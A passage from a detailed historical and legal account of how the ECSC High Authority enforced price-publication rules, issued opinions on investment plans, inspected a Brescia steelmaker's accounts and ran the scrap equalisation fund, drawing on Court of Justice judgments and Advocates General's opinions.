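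The Court decided Italy's case on the same day, 21 December 1954. *Italy v ECSC High Authority* follows the same reasoning, but Italy also argued from the convention that governed the Community's first years. This convention barred firms from the other five countries from selling in Italy below their list prices, which the margin would have allowed. The Court of Justice (1954) accepted both this argument and the one from the treaty. It annulled Article 1 of Decision 2/54, which contained the margin, and ordered the High Authority to pay its own costs and half of Italy's.

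The judges also examined whether the High Authority had properly consulted the Consultative Committee. Italy had raised this point too late, but the judges considered it on their own initiative because a failure to consult would have been enough to annul the decision. They found from the Committee's minutes that it had given its opinion.

The Court upheld everything else. It rejected the claim that the High Authority had misused its powers, holding that the High Authority had a duty to consider the treaty's wider aims, including low prices and the prevention of cartels, when it applied Article 60. The High Authority could pursue several aims at once as long as it did not sacrifice the main one. The Court also confirmed that the High Authority could supervise prices using its general power to demand information under Article 47. It upheld Decision 1/54 because it found nothing in the treaty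 that made every breach of the publication rules an act of discrimination.

After the judgment, a firm that gave every customer the same unlisted discount of 2% had not discriminated, but it had still broken the treaty by not publishing the lower price first. It also had to keep reporting deviations from its published prices twice a month. Some of these could be lawful, such as matching a rival's list price, but an ordinary discount was again an offence. The judgment therefore brought back the problem Lagrange had described, because firms that reported such discounts would be reporting their own infringements.

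The High Authority could at least make the lists more informative. Another surviving article of Decision 2/54 also required firms to publish their discounts for quantity, loyalty and seconds (substandard products). In 1956 the High Authority revised these requirements and exempted seconds, because one sale of imperfect steel is rarely comparable with another.

### Weakness or flexibility

Alter and Steinberg recount that two early historians of the Community disagreed about the margin. The economist William Diebold saw it as a sign that the High Authority could not enforce its rules, while the political scientist Ernst Haas saw it as evidence of flexibility. Alter and Steinberg side with Diebold. They describe the Community as mainly a "paper tiger" and find it ironic that the Court held only the High Authority to the rules.

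The first months of 1954 fit Diebold's interpretation well. The High Authority had told firms that any list published under the new system had to match their real prices on the day of publication. Yet most firms gave the full 2.5% discount from the start and kept it for about three months. If their lists had been accurate when published, they would have had no reason to discount to the limit immediately. Lagrange, who defended the margin, thought it very possible, even highly probable, that firms had kept their lists too high. Many seem to have treated the legal margin as a standard discount.

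Events later in the year give Haas's view some support. Discounts began to vary with the market, firms often published amendments to their price lists, and a few issued new lists without first agreeing on them with their competitors. But demand was recovering by then, and a firm had to publish a higher price before it could charge one. Firms therefore had a commercial reason to update their lists that they had lacked in 1953, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the margin.

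The change gave the High Authority regular figures on discounts that firms had previously hidden. That was a sensible exchange for a body with few inspectors and a whole industry breaking the rules. But the rules had already failed by then, and the High Authority might not have needed the change if it had been willing to fine the first few offenders in the summer of 1953.

### Fines for price offences

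The size of the possible fines may help explain the High Authority's reluctance to impose them. For a first price offence, the ceiling was twice the value of the irregular sales, however small the discount. A firm that sold 1,000 tonnes at 98 when its list price was 100 had given discounts totalling 2,000, but it risked a fine of up to 196,000, or 98 times the discount. The High Authority could choose a far lower figure, but it had no scale to guide it. In 1953 it would also have had to explain why it was punishing one firm for something most of that firm's competitors were doing.

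By the second half of the 1950s the High Authority was imposing fines, and appeals by two Italian firms brought the procedure before the Court. The Court decided the earlier appeal, *Acciaierie Laminatoi Magliano Alpi v High Authority*, in December 1957. The High Authority had to let a firm comment before fining it, and could invite comments by registered letter. The Court held that such a letter took effect as soon as the postman handed it to an employee at the firm's registered office, so a firm could not delay a fine by leaving the letter unopened.

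In the same judgment, the Court held that the fines for price offences also applied to firms that broke the publication rules. These rules included a duty to send price lists to the High Authority, so a breach might otherwise have counted only as withholding information, but the Court held that Article 60 was a special provision in this respect.

The ruling gave the High Authority a much stronger penalty for a missing price list than for withholding information. In the earlier example, a firm with an annual coal and steel turnover of 365 million faced a maximum fine of 3.65 million for withholding information. If the same firm sold steel for a month without a valid price list, and all of those sales counted as irregular, they would be worth about 30 million and the maximum fine would be about 60 million.

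The judges balanced this by interpreting their own power over fines broadly. They could reduce an excessive fine even if the firm had not asked them to, so a firm that had clearly broken the rules could still gain from an appeal.

The second appeal, by Macchiorlatti Dalmas e Figli, concerned both kinds of price offence: failure to follow the publication rules and discrimination between customers. The High Authority had fined the firm under Article 64, which covers such offences. The Court of Justice's *Case 1/59 Macchiorlatti Dalmas v High Authority* (1959), decided on 17 December, deals first with whether the appeal was admissible, then with whether the firm had committed the infringement, and finally with the amount of the fine as a separate issue. One of the five judges, Nicola Catalano, had defended the Monnet margin against Italy five years earlier as the High Authority's legal adviser.

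The law report, *Macchiorlatti Dalmas e Figli v. The High Authority* (1963), lists the factors relevant to setting the fine among the main points of the case. These factors mattered because Article 64 sets only the maximum fine, which depends on the value of the irregular sales and doubles for a repeated offence. Below that maximum, only the High Authority, when setting the fine, or the Court, when reviewing it, could make it proportionate.

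The High Authority kept revising the price rules for the rest of its existence. In the ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 22-63 of 11 December 1963 amending Decision No 4-53* (1963), it acknowledged that its original definition of prohibited practices "did not accurately and fully define the obligations" of firms. It amended that definition the same day, and the Commission did so again in 1972 and 1981, according to a later consolidated text of the ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 30-53 of 2 May 1953* (1953). The ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 14-64 of 8 July 1964* (1964) covered the business books and accounts that firms had to produce when officials came to check their prices. The steelmaker in Brescia had contested this duty several years before.

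## Declaring investment plans and the High Authority's opinions on them

The High Authority had much less power over a steel firm's investments than over its prices, for which it could impose heavy fines. Article 54 of the Treaty of Paris let it require coal and steel firms to declare their investment plans in advance, and then give its opinion on those plans. Firms could legally ignore these opinions in almost every case. The High Authority had issued 104 by the end of 1958. Some firms adjusted their plans, but few formally withdrew them. The High Authority considered its loans a more effective way to influence investment.

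### From a declaration to an opinion

Article 54 first applied on 1 October 1953, both to new plans and to work already under way. The High Authority had to judge firms' plans against its general objectives, which Article 46 required it to publish from time to time. The objectives covered modernisation, long-term direction of production and expansion of capacity. Under Article 19 in CVCE's text of the treaty, the High Authority had to submit them to the Consultative Committee and keep the Committee informed of the broad lines of its action on investment.

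The High Authority started to apply Article 54 before it had published any objectives, which surprised members of the Assembly. *Note introductive au Rapport de la Commission des Investissements* (De Menthon, 1954) summarises a meeting in December 1953 between the High Authority and the Assembly's investment committee. By then the High Authority had provisionally estimated that the Community could sell 50 million tonnes of steel a year within four or five years, compared with the 41.8 million it had produced in 1952. It told the committee that it would set objectives and consider firms' programmes in the light of them. Firms would keep the initiative and the responsibility, and the High Authority would not draw up an investment programme of its own.

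The committee found this hard to reconcile with a High Authority working paper that called for a "radical rationalisation" of the steel industry. Firms were to make fewer types of product, and each mill, and eventually each works, was to specialise. Some members argued that the High Authority could only achieve its objectives if it reviewed every investment, including those that firms financed themselves. Others feared a planned economy and pointed to the treaty's commitment to limited intervention. Article 54 allowed either policy, because it let the High Authority demand plans and comment on them but did not oblige it to.

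The High Authority waited until July 1955 to make declarations compulsory, and issued a second decision on them in July 1956. The Haute Autorité's *Septième rapport général sur l'activité de la Communauté* (1959), the French text of its annual report, gives the rules in force under the two decisions. A firm had to declare:

- a new installation that it expected to cost more than $500,000
- a replacement or conversion that it expected to cost more than $1 million
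- the construction or alteration of a steel furnace or hot-blast cupola (a furnace for melting iron), at any cost.

A mine that planned a new coal washery for $600,000 therefore had to declare it, but could replace an old one for $900,000 without declaring it. A steelworks had to declare even a small change to a furnace, because the High Authority was worried about the scarcity of scrap and even a cheap furnace could use a great deal of it. The limits worked less well for iron mines, where many modernisation projects cost too little to require a declaration.

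The firm had to send its declaration at least three months before it signed the first contracts or began work. This gave the High Authority time to respond before the firm had committed much money. Article 54 linked the duty to declare to the High Authority's general power to demand information under Article 47, so a firm that concealed a programme risked the fines for withholding information. The firm did not have to carry out the programme it declared, or keep to a particular design or timetable.

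The High Authority could choose which programmes to comment on, but it had to give an opinion if the firm asked for one. Before giving an opinion, it had to let the interested parties present their views. It then sent the firm the opinion, with reasons, and informed the firm's government. It also had to publish a list of its opinions, so outsiders could find out which firms had received one. Article 54 did not require a firm to wait for the opinion before starting work.

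### When an opinion was binding

An adverse opinion had legal force only if the firm would need subsidies, aid, protection or discrimination that the treaty prohibited, either to finance the construction or to run the plant afterwards. The opinion then counted as a decision, and the firm could use only its own funds for the programme. If it used other money, the High Authority could fine it up to the amount it had wrongly spent.

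Suppose a firm plans to build a $10 million rolling mill with $4 million of its own money and a $6 million unsecured bank loan, and will need an unlawful subsidy to run it. If the High Authority issues a binding opinion against the mill, the firm may still build it, but must pay the whole $10 million from its own funds. If it spends the borrowed $6 million anyway, the High Authority can fine it up to $6 million. A firm that already has $10 million of its own can go ahead without breaking this rule.

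British officials questioned the French negotiators about the article during the treaty talks. The French explained that a firm's "own funds" meant only money it had generated itself. They intended the prohibition to cover all unsecured loans, including those from banks as well as governments. When the British doubted that anyone could enforce such a strict rule, the French pointed to the High Authority's powers to obtain and check information and to impose heavy fines.

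The British then asked whether the article would restrain an excessive expansion of German steelmaking, and got what they considered a "formal and pious answer". The French replied that the High Authority would act in the interests of the whole Community, and that they did not mean the article to hold down capacity in any country. They wanted to limit only expansion that a country might pursue for self-sufficiency and that would need protection from competitors to survive. William Tomlinson, an American diplomat at the meeting, added that he had understood the plan would emphasise increasing production.

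The text of Article 54 fits the French explanation fairly well, although the French may have had reasons to play down a purpose that would have offended West Germany. The article gave the High Authority no means to stop an efficient German firm from expanding with its own money. Even if such a firm borrowed the money, the High Authority could only advise it.

The High Authority's binding power to prohibit outside finance seems to have played little part in its routine work. Its account of the 27 opinions it issued in 1958 mentions no such prohibition.

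### Two letters to a tube maker

Soon after declarations became compulsory, a firm tried to challenge an ordinary adverse opinion in court. The Société des usines à tubes de la Sarre, a tube maker with its registered office in Paris, had declared an investment programme, and the High Authority opposed the programme in a letter of 19 December 1956. The firm sued on 23 January 1957. The High Authority sent a second letter on 27 February, and the firm sued over that letter too on 25 March.

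The firm asked the Court either to annul the opinion or to reject the firm's own action. It argued that the opinion could be annulled for breaching several articles of the treaty, including those on the Community's aims and on the duty to give reasons, or that the action could be rejected because an opinion had no direct or indirect legal effect. The second request makes sense if the firm mainly wanted to know whether it could build, since a ruling that the opinion had no legal force would have answered that question almost as well as an annulment.

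It also complained about the reasons it had received, the delay and how the High Authority had treated it. The High Authority answered that nobody could bring an annulment action against a mere opinion, and Lagrange, again the Advocate General, agreed.

In *Usines à Tubes de la Sarre v High Authority*, decided on 10 December 1957, the European Court of Justice rejected both actions as inadmissible. The first letter gave no reasons. The Court held that reasons were an essential part of an opinion, so this letter was not an opinion and there was nothing to annul. The second letter was a proper opinion, but the firm could not challenge it because an opinion under the fourth paragraph of Article 54 was only advice.

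To challenge the opinion, the firm had to show that it was really a decision under another name. The law report, *Société des Usines à Tubes de la Sarre v. The High Authority* (1966), lists the possibility of a "disguised decision" among the main points of the case, along with whether the High Authority had to issue its opinion by a certain date. Even if good administration required a prompt reply, a late opinion did not become a decision that the firm could challenge.

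The Court added that a firm was free to disregard an adverse opinion, but that if it did so, it accepted any risks that might follow indirectly from a situation it had helped to create. The Court did not specify those risks, but a steelworks that expanded against advice might, for example, later be unable to buy enough scrap.

Under this judgment, a firm could suffer a serious loss if a bank refused it a loan because of an adverse opinion, yet the firm could not have the opinion annulled. A firm that received a binding opinion could challenge it, because it had the force of a decision. The judgment was sound on the wording of the treaty, which says that opinions do not bind. But to the extent that opinions worked through other people's reactions, the Court was less able to protect firms from bad ones.

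The High Authority had to give reasons for its opinions. A letter that simply opposed a project was not enough, so a firm could see the argument against its plans and either answer it or change the part that had caused the objection.

### How many firms changed their plans

Between January 1956 and December 1958, firms sent the High Authority 320 declarations covering 490 projects, worth almost $2 billion. It commented on roughly a third of them. In 1958, it received 96 declarations and issued 27 opinions, of which eight concerned coal, three iron ore and 16 steel.

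Most of the coal opinions and all three on iron ore encouraged firms to expand. Seven of the steel opinions were also favourable, for instance to projects that would produce more pig iron or make high-quality steel with little scrap. The other nine warned firms about new steelworks that would need to buy more scrap. About one in ten of the programmes declared that year received an adverse opinion.

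The Haute Autorité report gives some evidence that the procedure worked. Fewer firms proposed steelworks that would use a lot of scrap in 1958 than in 1957. Those that did had quite often started other work to offset the extra demand, by increasing their own pig iron capacity or reducing the scrap that other plants in their group needed. Some firms that still received an adverse opinion later considered changing their programmes. The High Authority believed that its opinions had helped to reduce the expected shortage of scrap.

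The High Authority had an interest in reaching this conclusion because it was reporting to the Assembly on its own work. Its figures on the programmes firms declared allow a rough check. Open-hearth and electric furnaces could use large amounts of scrap, while blast furnaces produced the pig iron that could replace it.

| Year | Declarations | Value of all programmes | Blast furnaces and ore preparation | Open-hearth, electric and similar furnaces |
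|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 123 | $852 million | $198 million | $83 million |
| 1957 | 101 | $454 million | $90 million | About zero, after corrections to earlier declarations |
| 1958 | 96 | $677 million | $165 million | $16 million |

Declared spending on the furnaces that worried the High Authority fell by about 80% between 1956 and 1958, while spending on blast furnaces and ore preparation fell by only 17%. Firms were moving in the direction the High Authority recommended, but they had other reasons to do so. Steel demand weakened in 1957, and some firms were turning to new processes that made steel by blowing oxygen through molten iron. From 1957, the scrap equalisation fund, a compulsory scheme for sharing the cost of imported scrap, also made heavy scrap use more expensive by charging a supplementary rate. The totals don't show how much of the change came from the High Authority's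 opinions.

Firms also often revised their plans without any adverse opinion. Between 1954 and 1957, steel firms spent only 73% to 89% of what they had forecast for the coming year in the High Authority's annual surveys. The surveys included projects that firms were merely considering, so declared programmes were probably firmer. Even so, a firm that reduced a project after receiving an opinion might have reduced it anyway.

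Few firms that received adverse opinions seem to have abandoned their projects altogether. By early 1959, firms had cancelled or formally reduced only a very small number of earlier declarations, though a programme that was still declared was not necessarily under construction. Spending on open-hearth steelworks fell only slightly, from $54 million in 1956 to $52 million in 1957, probably because firms were still completing earlier projects.

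Firms therefore paid some attention to these opinions, but a determined firm could still build a furnace that the High Authority had objected to.

Leaving firms free to disagree with the High Authority also had some merit, because its advice could be wrong. The High Authority estimated in its general objectives that the Community would need 306 million tonnes of hard coal in 1960, while the programmes it knew of would allow mines to produce only 261 million. So in 1958 it encouraged coal firms to expand, although they were already struggling to sell their coal. The next year it asked governments to let it restrict coal production. A firm that had rejected the advice to expand would have had less unwanted capacity.

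### Loans, banks and governments

An adverse opinion might still have hurt a firm by making it harder to raise money. The clearest evidence comes from the High Authority's own lending. The Haute Autorité report calls the High Authority's financial powers under Article 54 "more effective" than opinions. It says that in 1958 firms applied for $300 million in loans, but the High Authority had only $50 million to lend, so it selected the projects that best matched its general objectives.

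The High Authority's lending closely followed its advice. By the end of 1958 it had lent $196.65 million for industrial investment from loans it had raised in the United States and Switzerland. Of this, $26.69 million went to blast furnaces and related plant, $11.42 million to ore preparation, and $0.54 million, or less than 0.3% of the total, to steelmaking furnaces.

The High Authority also kept some control after paying out a loan. One company that had received a loan in 1957 could not carry out the programme on the agreed terms. The loan contract allowed the High Authority to demand repayment, so the company returned the money and the High Authority lent it to other firms in the same country. An opinion alone gave the High Authority no comparable control over a firm that changed its plans.

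This influence reached only part of the industry, because firms that did not need a High Authority loan could not lose one by ignoring an opinion. At the start of 1958, coal and steel firms planned to invest about $1.3 billion that year, and the $50 million in new loans could cover less than 4% of it. Most investment had to come from firms' own funds or other lenders.

The case that the opinions affected lending by commercial banks is weaker. The High Authority deposited some of its funds with banks in the six countries, which helped them make medium-term loans for coal and steel investment. But the banks lent under their own responsibility, so they did not have to follow its opinions. They could have learned from the published list that a borrower had received an opinion, and a cautious lender might then have asked to see it. However, the High Authority does not mention any bank that refused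 a firm a loan because of an opinion when it discusses those it issued in 1958.

It also does not mention a government that stopped a project after receiving an adverse opinion. Governments had more ways to act than banks did, because some owned or helped to finance coal or steel firms. But they might have wanted a new steelworks for the jobs, even if the High Authority had concerns about scrap. They received a copy of the opinion but had no duty to act on it.

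The High Authority gained stronger control over one large investor. In 1958 it allowed a steel company controlled by the German industrial group Krupp to buy a majority stake in Bochumer Verein, another steelmaker. Together the firms had produced 3.1 million tonnes of crude steel in 1956, or 5.5% of the Community's output. The High Authority did not think this share would let them obstruct competition, but it was concerned about what they might build later with Krupp's money, so its merger decision placed their future steel investments under special control.

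An ordinary opinion was least likely to influence a firm like Krupp, which could pay for large projects without a loan from the High Authority. The special control suggests that the High Authority did not want to rely on advice alone in such a case. But it could impose this condition only because the firms needed its permission to merge, so it had no similar opportunity when a rich firm built a new works instead of buying a rival.

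### The strip mill at Bagnoli

A later dispute shows how the Commission bargained over an investment when it ran the procedure, and how little a favourable opinion helped once the market had changed. On 16 May 1979 Italsider, a subsidiary of the Italian state steel group Finsider, declared a programme under Decision 22/66, the High Authority's 1966 decision on investment information. The programme included a wide strip mill at Bagnoli, near Naples, which Italsider expected to open in July 1982 with a capacity of 1 million tonnes a year.

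Lenz (1985), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Lenz*, recounts that the Commission was at first reluctant to approve of the plan because it feared that firms would produce too many coils (rolls of steel strip) in 1983. Italsider also wanted a loan under Article 54, and its representatives met the Commission on 12 May 1980 to explain the project. They now expected to finish construction in December 1982 and, after trials, to bring the mill into service by August 1983.

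They also gave a maximum output for the mill for each year: 65,000 tonnes in 1983, 715,000 in 1984, 835,000 in 1985 and 1 million in 1986. Italsider would close or convert other plants as part of the steel industry's restructuring. The Commission delivered a favourable opinion on 31 May, 19 days after the meeting and just over a year after the original declaration.

This is good evidence that an opinion could have an effect before the Commission issued it. Italsider offered assurances about the year that worried the Commission, and it had a loan application at stake. But it apparently built the mill with a larger capacity than it had originally planned, even though it had received the opinion for a smaller one.

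The Commission introduced compulsory production quotas for steel in October 1980, five months after its opinion. At first, a firm could ask for a larger quota if it had opened a new plant. The Commission removed this option at the end of July 1983, just as the Bagnoli mill was due to come into service. In June 1983, Finsider asked for additional quotas of 1.2 million tonnes of rolled products, and it repeated the request in December and the following February. It argued that it could have used the old rule if the mill had opened on the original date. The Commission refused in April 1984 because the quota rules then in force did not permit such an increase and, in its view, Finsider had no legitimate expectation of one.

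Finsider brought two cases, one against the new quota rules and one against the refusal. It argued that the Commission had approved the mill and then made it impossible to run profitably. It said the Commission had breached a legitimate expectation and contradicted its own earlier statements about the group's competitiveness and contribution to restructuring. The Commission answered, among other things, that Bagnoli would not have met the conditions of the old rule either.

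Lenz advised the Court to dismiss both cases. He thought the opinion was "merely advice" based on conditions in 1980, not an approval, and could not guarantee that the investment would succeed. He warned that if such opinions limited the Commission's later decisions on quotas, its crisis powers might stop working. Finsider could also transfer production allowances to Bagnoli from plants it had closed or was about to close, and Lenz calculated that this would let the mill operate above the Community average for its sector.

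Lenz's reasoning extended the Court's 1957 warning to the tube maker that a firm took a risk if it built against an adverse opinion. Finsider had built with a favourable opinion, but Lenz thought it still had to bear the risk that demand would fall. He was probably right that the Commission needed to be free to respond to a crisis. But a firm had less reason to follow the Commission's advice if it could expect no protection for doing so, unless it also wanted a loan.

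## A Brescia steelmaker refuses to open its accounts, 1958 to 1960

The High Authority relied on firms' own figures for the levy, prices and investment plans, and sent inspectors to check them. In the autumn of 1958, Acciaieria e Tubificio di Brescia, an Italian company that made steel and engineering equipment, showed the inspectors its steel records but refused to show them accounts that also covered its engineering works. The dispute lasted until April 1960, when the Court rejected the firm's appeal. Any regulator responsible for only part of a company's business can face the same problem, because the figures it needs may be in accounts that cover the whole company.

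### The inspection and the exchange of letters

Karl Roemer, the Advocate General in the case, explains in *Opinion of mr advocate-general Roemer* (1960) that the company's two works had once been separate companies and still ran separately. One made steel and sold it to outside customers. The other made machine components and equipment, particularly for power stations, and bought its steel plate from outside suppliers. But the merged company published a single balance sheet and profit and loss account.

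On 16 September 1958 the High Authority gave one of its inspectors a written order to examine the firm. Three experts worked there from 11 to 24 October and on three days in November. They asked for commercial documents and accounts that the two works shared, and broke off the inspection after the management refused for what it called reasons of principle.

A member of the High Authority wrote to the firm on 5 February 1959, saying it had withheld records such as bank statements and the sales account. He reminded the firm that inspectors had the powers of national tax officials. He warned that the High Authority would adopt a decision against the firm if it did not give the inspectors everything they needed at their next visit.

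The firm replied a week later that it had already shown the inspectors all its steel records and every bank statement they had specifically requested. They had checked its sales figure against these documents and found no discrepancy. It objected to producing the profit and loss account because this also covered engineering. It asked the High Authority to consider why a company with mixed production might want to keep at least part of its other business free from inspection. Roemer thought the firm wanted an amicable arrangement, but the High Authority did not respond in the same spirit.

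### The order and the request to suspend it

On 15 April 1959 the High Authority adopted a binding decision ordering the firm to give the inspectors all the information they needed and to make all its books and accounts available during normal working hours. The decision specifically mentioned invoices, bank records, and the sales and charges accounts that fed into the profit and loss account.

The High Authority wanted to find out the value of any sales that broke the price rules and, where appropriate, the firm's annual turnover. It needed these figures partly to work out the maximum fines it could impose. Those maximums depended only on coal and steel sales, so it first had to separate these from the firm's engineering sales.

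The firm appealed on 8 June. The Court of Justice's judgment, *Acciaieria di Brescia v High Authority* (1960), classes the firm's complaints as infringement of the treaty, infringement of essential procedural requirements, and misuse of powers. The firm also asked the Court to suspend the decision until judgment. The President of the Court heard both sides on 26 June and refused the request the same day.

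The firm's main argument for suspension was that the High Authority's duty to keep business secrets might not cover information from an inspection that the Court later found unlawful. The President of the Court of Justice answered in *Acciaieria e Tubificio di Brescia v High Authority* (1959) that a duty protecting lawfully obtained information applied "a fortiori", or with even greater force, to information obtained unlawfully.

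The firm also argued that its appeal would become pointless once the High Authority had the figures. The President disagreed, because the Court would still have to decide whether the High Authority had a right to them. The firm had to show that it would suffer serious damage without a suspension, and it had not. The President did not consider whether the inspection was urgent.

The secrecy rule also helped the High Authority, which had argued that an inspection could do no appreciable damage because it could not disclose what it learned. A firm could sue for damages over a leak, but only after the harm had occurred, and it might have trouble proving that the leak had lost it a contract. The High Authority could also still use what it found to fine the firm.

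Without a suspension, the firm risked a large penalty if it kept its accounts closed. The High Authority sent it the decision with a letter dated 30 April 1959, 340 days before the judgment. If the High Authority had imposed the maximum daily penalty payment for that whole period, the firm would have owed 17 days' steel turnover, or about 4.7% of its annual steel turnover, on top of any fine.

### Whether the High Authority needed a reason to inspect

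The firm argued that the High Authority had to request information before it inspected, and could then inspect only if the firm's answer or refusal, together with particular facts about the firm, made a check necessary. Its best argument was the general principle of administrative law that an authority must use the least burdensome measure that will achieve its purpose. A written question is less intrusive than several weeks of inspections. The firm also cited German cartel law. Commentators on that law thought the cartel office had to ask for information first, and could examine a firm's records only if the firm refused or answered inadequately.

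The High Authority answered that it could not enforce the common market's rules without obtaining and checking information. It argued that the treaty itself required firms to cooperate, and that a decision under Article 47 only established that a firm had refused, which made a penalty possible.

Roemer did not think Article 47 required the High Authority to ask for information before inspecting a firm, even though the article mentions information before checks. He nevertheless accepted the firm's argument that the High Authority had to use the least burdensome measure, and he found support for it in the treaty's commitment to limited intervention. He concluded that the High Authority could generally inspect a firm only if it could show a special need, for example because the firm had refused to give information or there was good reason to doubt what it had given. It could not inspect as a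 precaution or as a matter of routine.

He was more lenient about requests for information. The High Authority always had to know what was happening in the two industries, so a general need for information was enough to justify a request. But if a firm resisted a request or an inspection, he thought the High Authority had to issue a formal decision, because Article 47 was too general to tell the firm exactly what to do. The decision had to specify the documents, years and subjects, and could not leave the inspectors to choose them. The firm would then know what it had to produce, and the Court would have a definite order to review.

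Roemer's requirement for a special need would have made the price rules much harder to enforce. Since buyers had no reason to report hidden discounts, the High Authority would often have had no grounds to suspect a firm until it saw the invoices. Routine inspections could also deter firms that had not yet attracted suspicion. But without some limit, the High Authority could inspect an unpopular firm repeatedly and never explain why.

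The High Authority's record up to then gave little cause for that fear. Lagrange wrote in July 1960, in *The Role of the Court of Justice of the European Communities*, that the High Authority could be criticized only for often using its powers too slowly and with too little determination, not for abusing them.

### Whether inspectors had all the powers of tax officials

The High Authority interpreted Article 86 as giving its inspectors the full powers of national tax officials in every inspection. The firm called the article an "instrumental provision", meaning that it governed how inspectors carried out checks that another article allowed.

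Roemer agreed with the firm, but he thought national tax law could still help interpret Article 47. German tax inspectors could examine a company's books without any evidence of irregularities. French inspectors could arrive unannounced, while Italian officials with special authorisation could enter business premises and inspect accounts. Roemer concluded that the High Authority needed special grounds when it investigated prices or competition, but not when it acted like a tax office, such as when it checked the levy.

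This meant that the High Authority could check the Brescia firm's turnover, which might matter for the levy, but could not search for irregular sales without giving a reason. The distinction would have been hard to maintain during an inspection, because an invoice for 50 tonnes of steel bars shows the price as well as the tonnage an inspector needs to check for the levy. An inspector checking the levy could easily find a hidden discount, and Roemer did not explain what should happen then.

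### Accounts that covered both businesses

The firm most wanted to protect its engineering business, which the treaty did not cover. The High Authority said that a mixed firm's accounts could not be separated, and that it had to inspect all of them to do its work. In court it argued that such accounts might be separable in theory but not in practice.

Suppose a firm that does both steel and engineering work has bank receipts of 100 million in a year and steel invoices totalling 60 million. The firm says the other 40 million came from engineering. If 5 million of that actually came from steel sales that it didn't record as steel, the steel records could still look complete. Inspectors could find the missing sales only by checking the engineering receipts as well. The engineering records could also reveal a secret discount, in which the firm charges a customer the full list price for steel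 but compensates the customer with an underpriced machine.

The firm answered that in practice it kept separate accounts for the two businesses, from raw materials to finished products, and it explained the system in detail to the Court. It argued that the High Authority could inspect the steelworks and its records without opening those of the engineering works. It also had a commercial reason to object, since engineering competitors that made no steel did not have to show their books to the High Authority's price inspectors.

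Roemer recognised that a mixed firm might record steel transactions in its other accounts. The treaty sometimes let the High Authority act outside coal and steel, for instance by financing new activities in other industries. But he thought the High Authority had to keep such "encroachments" to what was absolutely necessary. In his view, it could inspect non-steel accounts only in special circumstances, such as when it had good reason to believe that the firm had made an error or deliberately kept irregular accounts.

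Roemer found no such reason in this case. The inspectors had already spent more than two weeks at the firm and written reports, so the High Authority could have explained exactly why it needed the shared accounts, but it had not. He also thought the High Authority could work out the firm's turnover from the sales and stock accounts, without the profit and loss account.

His criticism of the High Authority's reasons was fair, because the High Authority had relied on a general claim about mixed firms even though it had detailed evidence about this one. His requirement of suspicion was less practical, because a firm that recorded steel sales as engineering income could refuse to show the accounts containing the evidence, and its steel records might give no sign of the misrecording.

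Roemer also objected that the order was too broad. The High Authority wanted the documents the firm had withheld, but it had demanded every book and account, including those its inspectors had already examined. He considered this a misuse of powers. On 11 February 1960 he advised the Court to annul the decision and order the High Authority to pay the costs.

### The judgment of April 1960

The Court rejected the firm's appeal on 4 April 1960. It accepted none of the grounds on which Roemer had proposed annulment, and the order to produce all the company's books and accounts remained in force. *Economic and Political Unity in Europe*, in Bulletin From the European Community, reported that the Court had supported the High Authority's main contention, that firms had to submit to checks or risk heavy fines and that inspectors only had to present their instruction papers.

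An inspector's written instructions were now enough to oblige a firm to cooperate, so the High Authority did not have to persuade the firm that there were grounds for suspicion. Roemer, by contrast, had thought that the High Authority generally needed a reason to inspect a particular firm.

According to the summary of the Court of Justice's *Acciaieria E Tubificio di Brescia v. The High Authority* (1960), a firm that believed officials were exceeding their mission still had the right to request a prior decision from the High Authority. The firm could then challenge that decision in court. Roemer had also wanted a formal decision in disputed cases, but he had made the High Authority responsible for issuing one, whereas here the firm had to request it.

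According to the same summary, a firm alleging misuse of powers had to specify the improper aims it thought the High Authority was pursuing. Roemer had found a misuse simply because the order covered more documents than the High Authority needed. Under the stricter requirement, a firm could not establish misuse just by showing that an order was too broad.

### Later rules on books and inspections

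Four years after the judgment, the High Authority made firms' duties more specific. The ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 14-64 of 8 July 1964 on business books* (1964) required every coal and steel firm to keep records for price inspections, including orders, invoices, a chronological record of all sales, a cash book, and statements for each bank account. From November 1964, firms had to be able to produce their records for the current year and at least the previous five.

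The High Authority particularly wanted to stop firms from avoiding checks by claiming that they had no accounts. The list also provided some of the precision that Roemer had found lacking in the Brescia order. But it was only a minimum, and firms still had to produce any other books the High Authority needed for its work. The list made no exception for accounts that a steelworks shared with another business.

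At Brescia, about five months passed between the refusal and the binding decision. The European Commission later found a way to avoid this delay. Its *Commission Decision of 27 July 1977 concerning checks to be made* (1977) ordered an inspection of Stahlwerke Röchling-Burbach, a West German steel firm, starting on 18 August. The Commission had its officials hand the decision to a representative of the firm immediately before the checks began. The firm had no time to prepare, and any refusal would immediately breach a binding decision.

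*Commission Decision No 379/84/ECSC of 15 February 1984* (European Commission, 1984) defined the powers of the Commission's inspectors for the whole Community. They could enter a firm's premises and look through its books to select the relevant ones, a selection the Brescia firm had tried to make itself.

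## The scrap equalisation fund and the firms that resisted it

The inspectors at Brescia wanted to know what a firm had sold. The High Authority also had to find out what steel firms bought, because from April 1954 it made them share the extra cost of imported scrap through the scrap equalisation fund. The compulsory scheme ran for only four and a half years, but some firms refused to pay, others under-declared their scrap, and the Commission was still sending out bills in 1969.

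### How firms shared the cost of imports

Steelmakers melt scrap to make new steel, and in the early 1950s the Community did not have enough of it. Firms had to import the rest at a higher price. If the High Authority had done nothing, sellers inside the Community could have raised their prices to match, and steel firms would have paid the import price for all their scrap. The fund was meant to prevent this by paying importers the difference between the two prices. It recovered the money from every steel firm that bought scrap, wherever the scrap came from.

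The scheme began as a voluntary arrangement in 1953 and became compulsory the next year (Lagrange, 1959, *Opinion of Mr Lagrange*). Article 53 of the treaty required the Council's unanimous consent for a compulsory arrangement, so all six governments had agreed to it.

A firm paid a contribution on each tonne of scrap it bought, but nothing on scrap from its own works, such as the ends it cut off steel bars. Suppose the scheme has only two members, firms A and B, and each buys 100,000 tonnes of scrap a year. Scrap costs $40 a tonne inside the Community and $60 abroad, and 50,000 of the 200,000 tonnes are imports. The fund has to pay importers $20 a tonne, or $1 million in all. The table shows what happens if firm B declares only 60,000 tonnes.

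| | Both firms declare everything | Firm B leaves out 40,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Total tonnage declared | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| Contribution per tonne | $5.00 | $6.25 |
| Firm A pays | $500,000 | $625,000 |
| Firm B pays | $500,000 | $375,000 |

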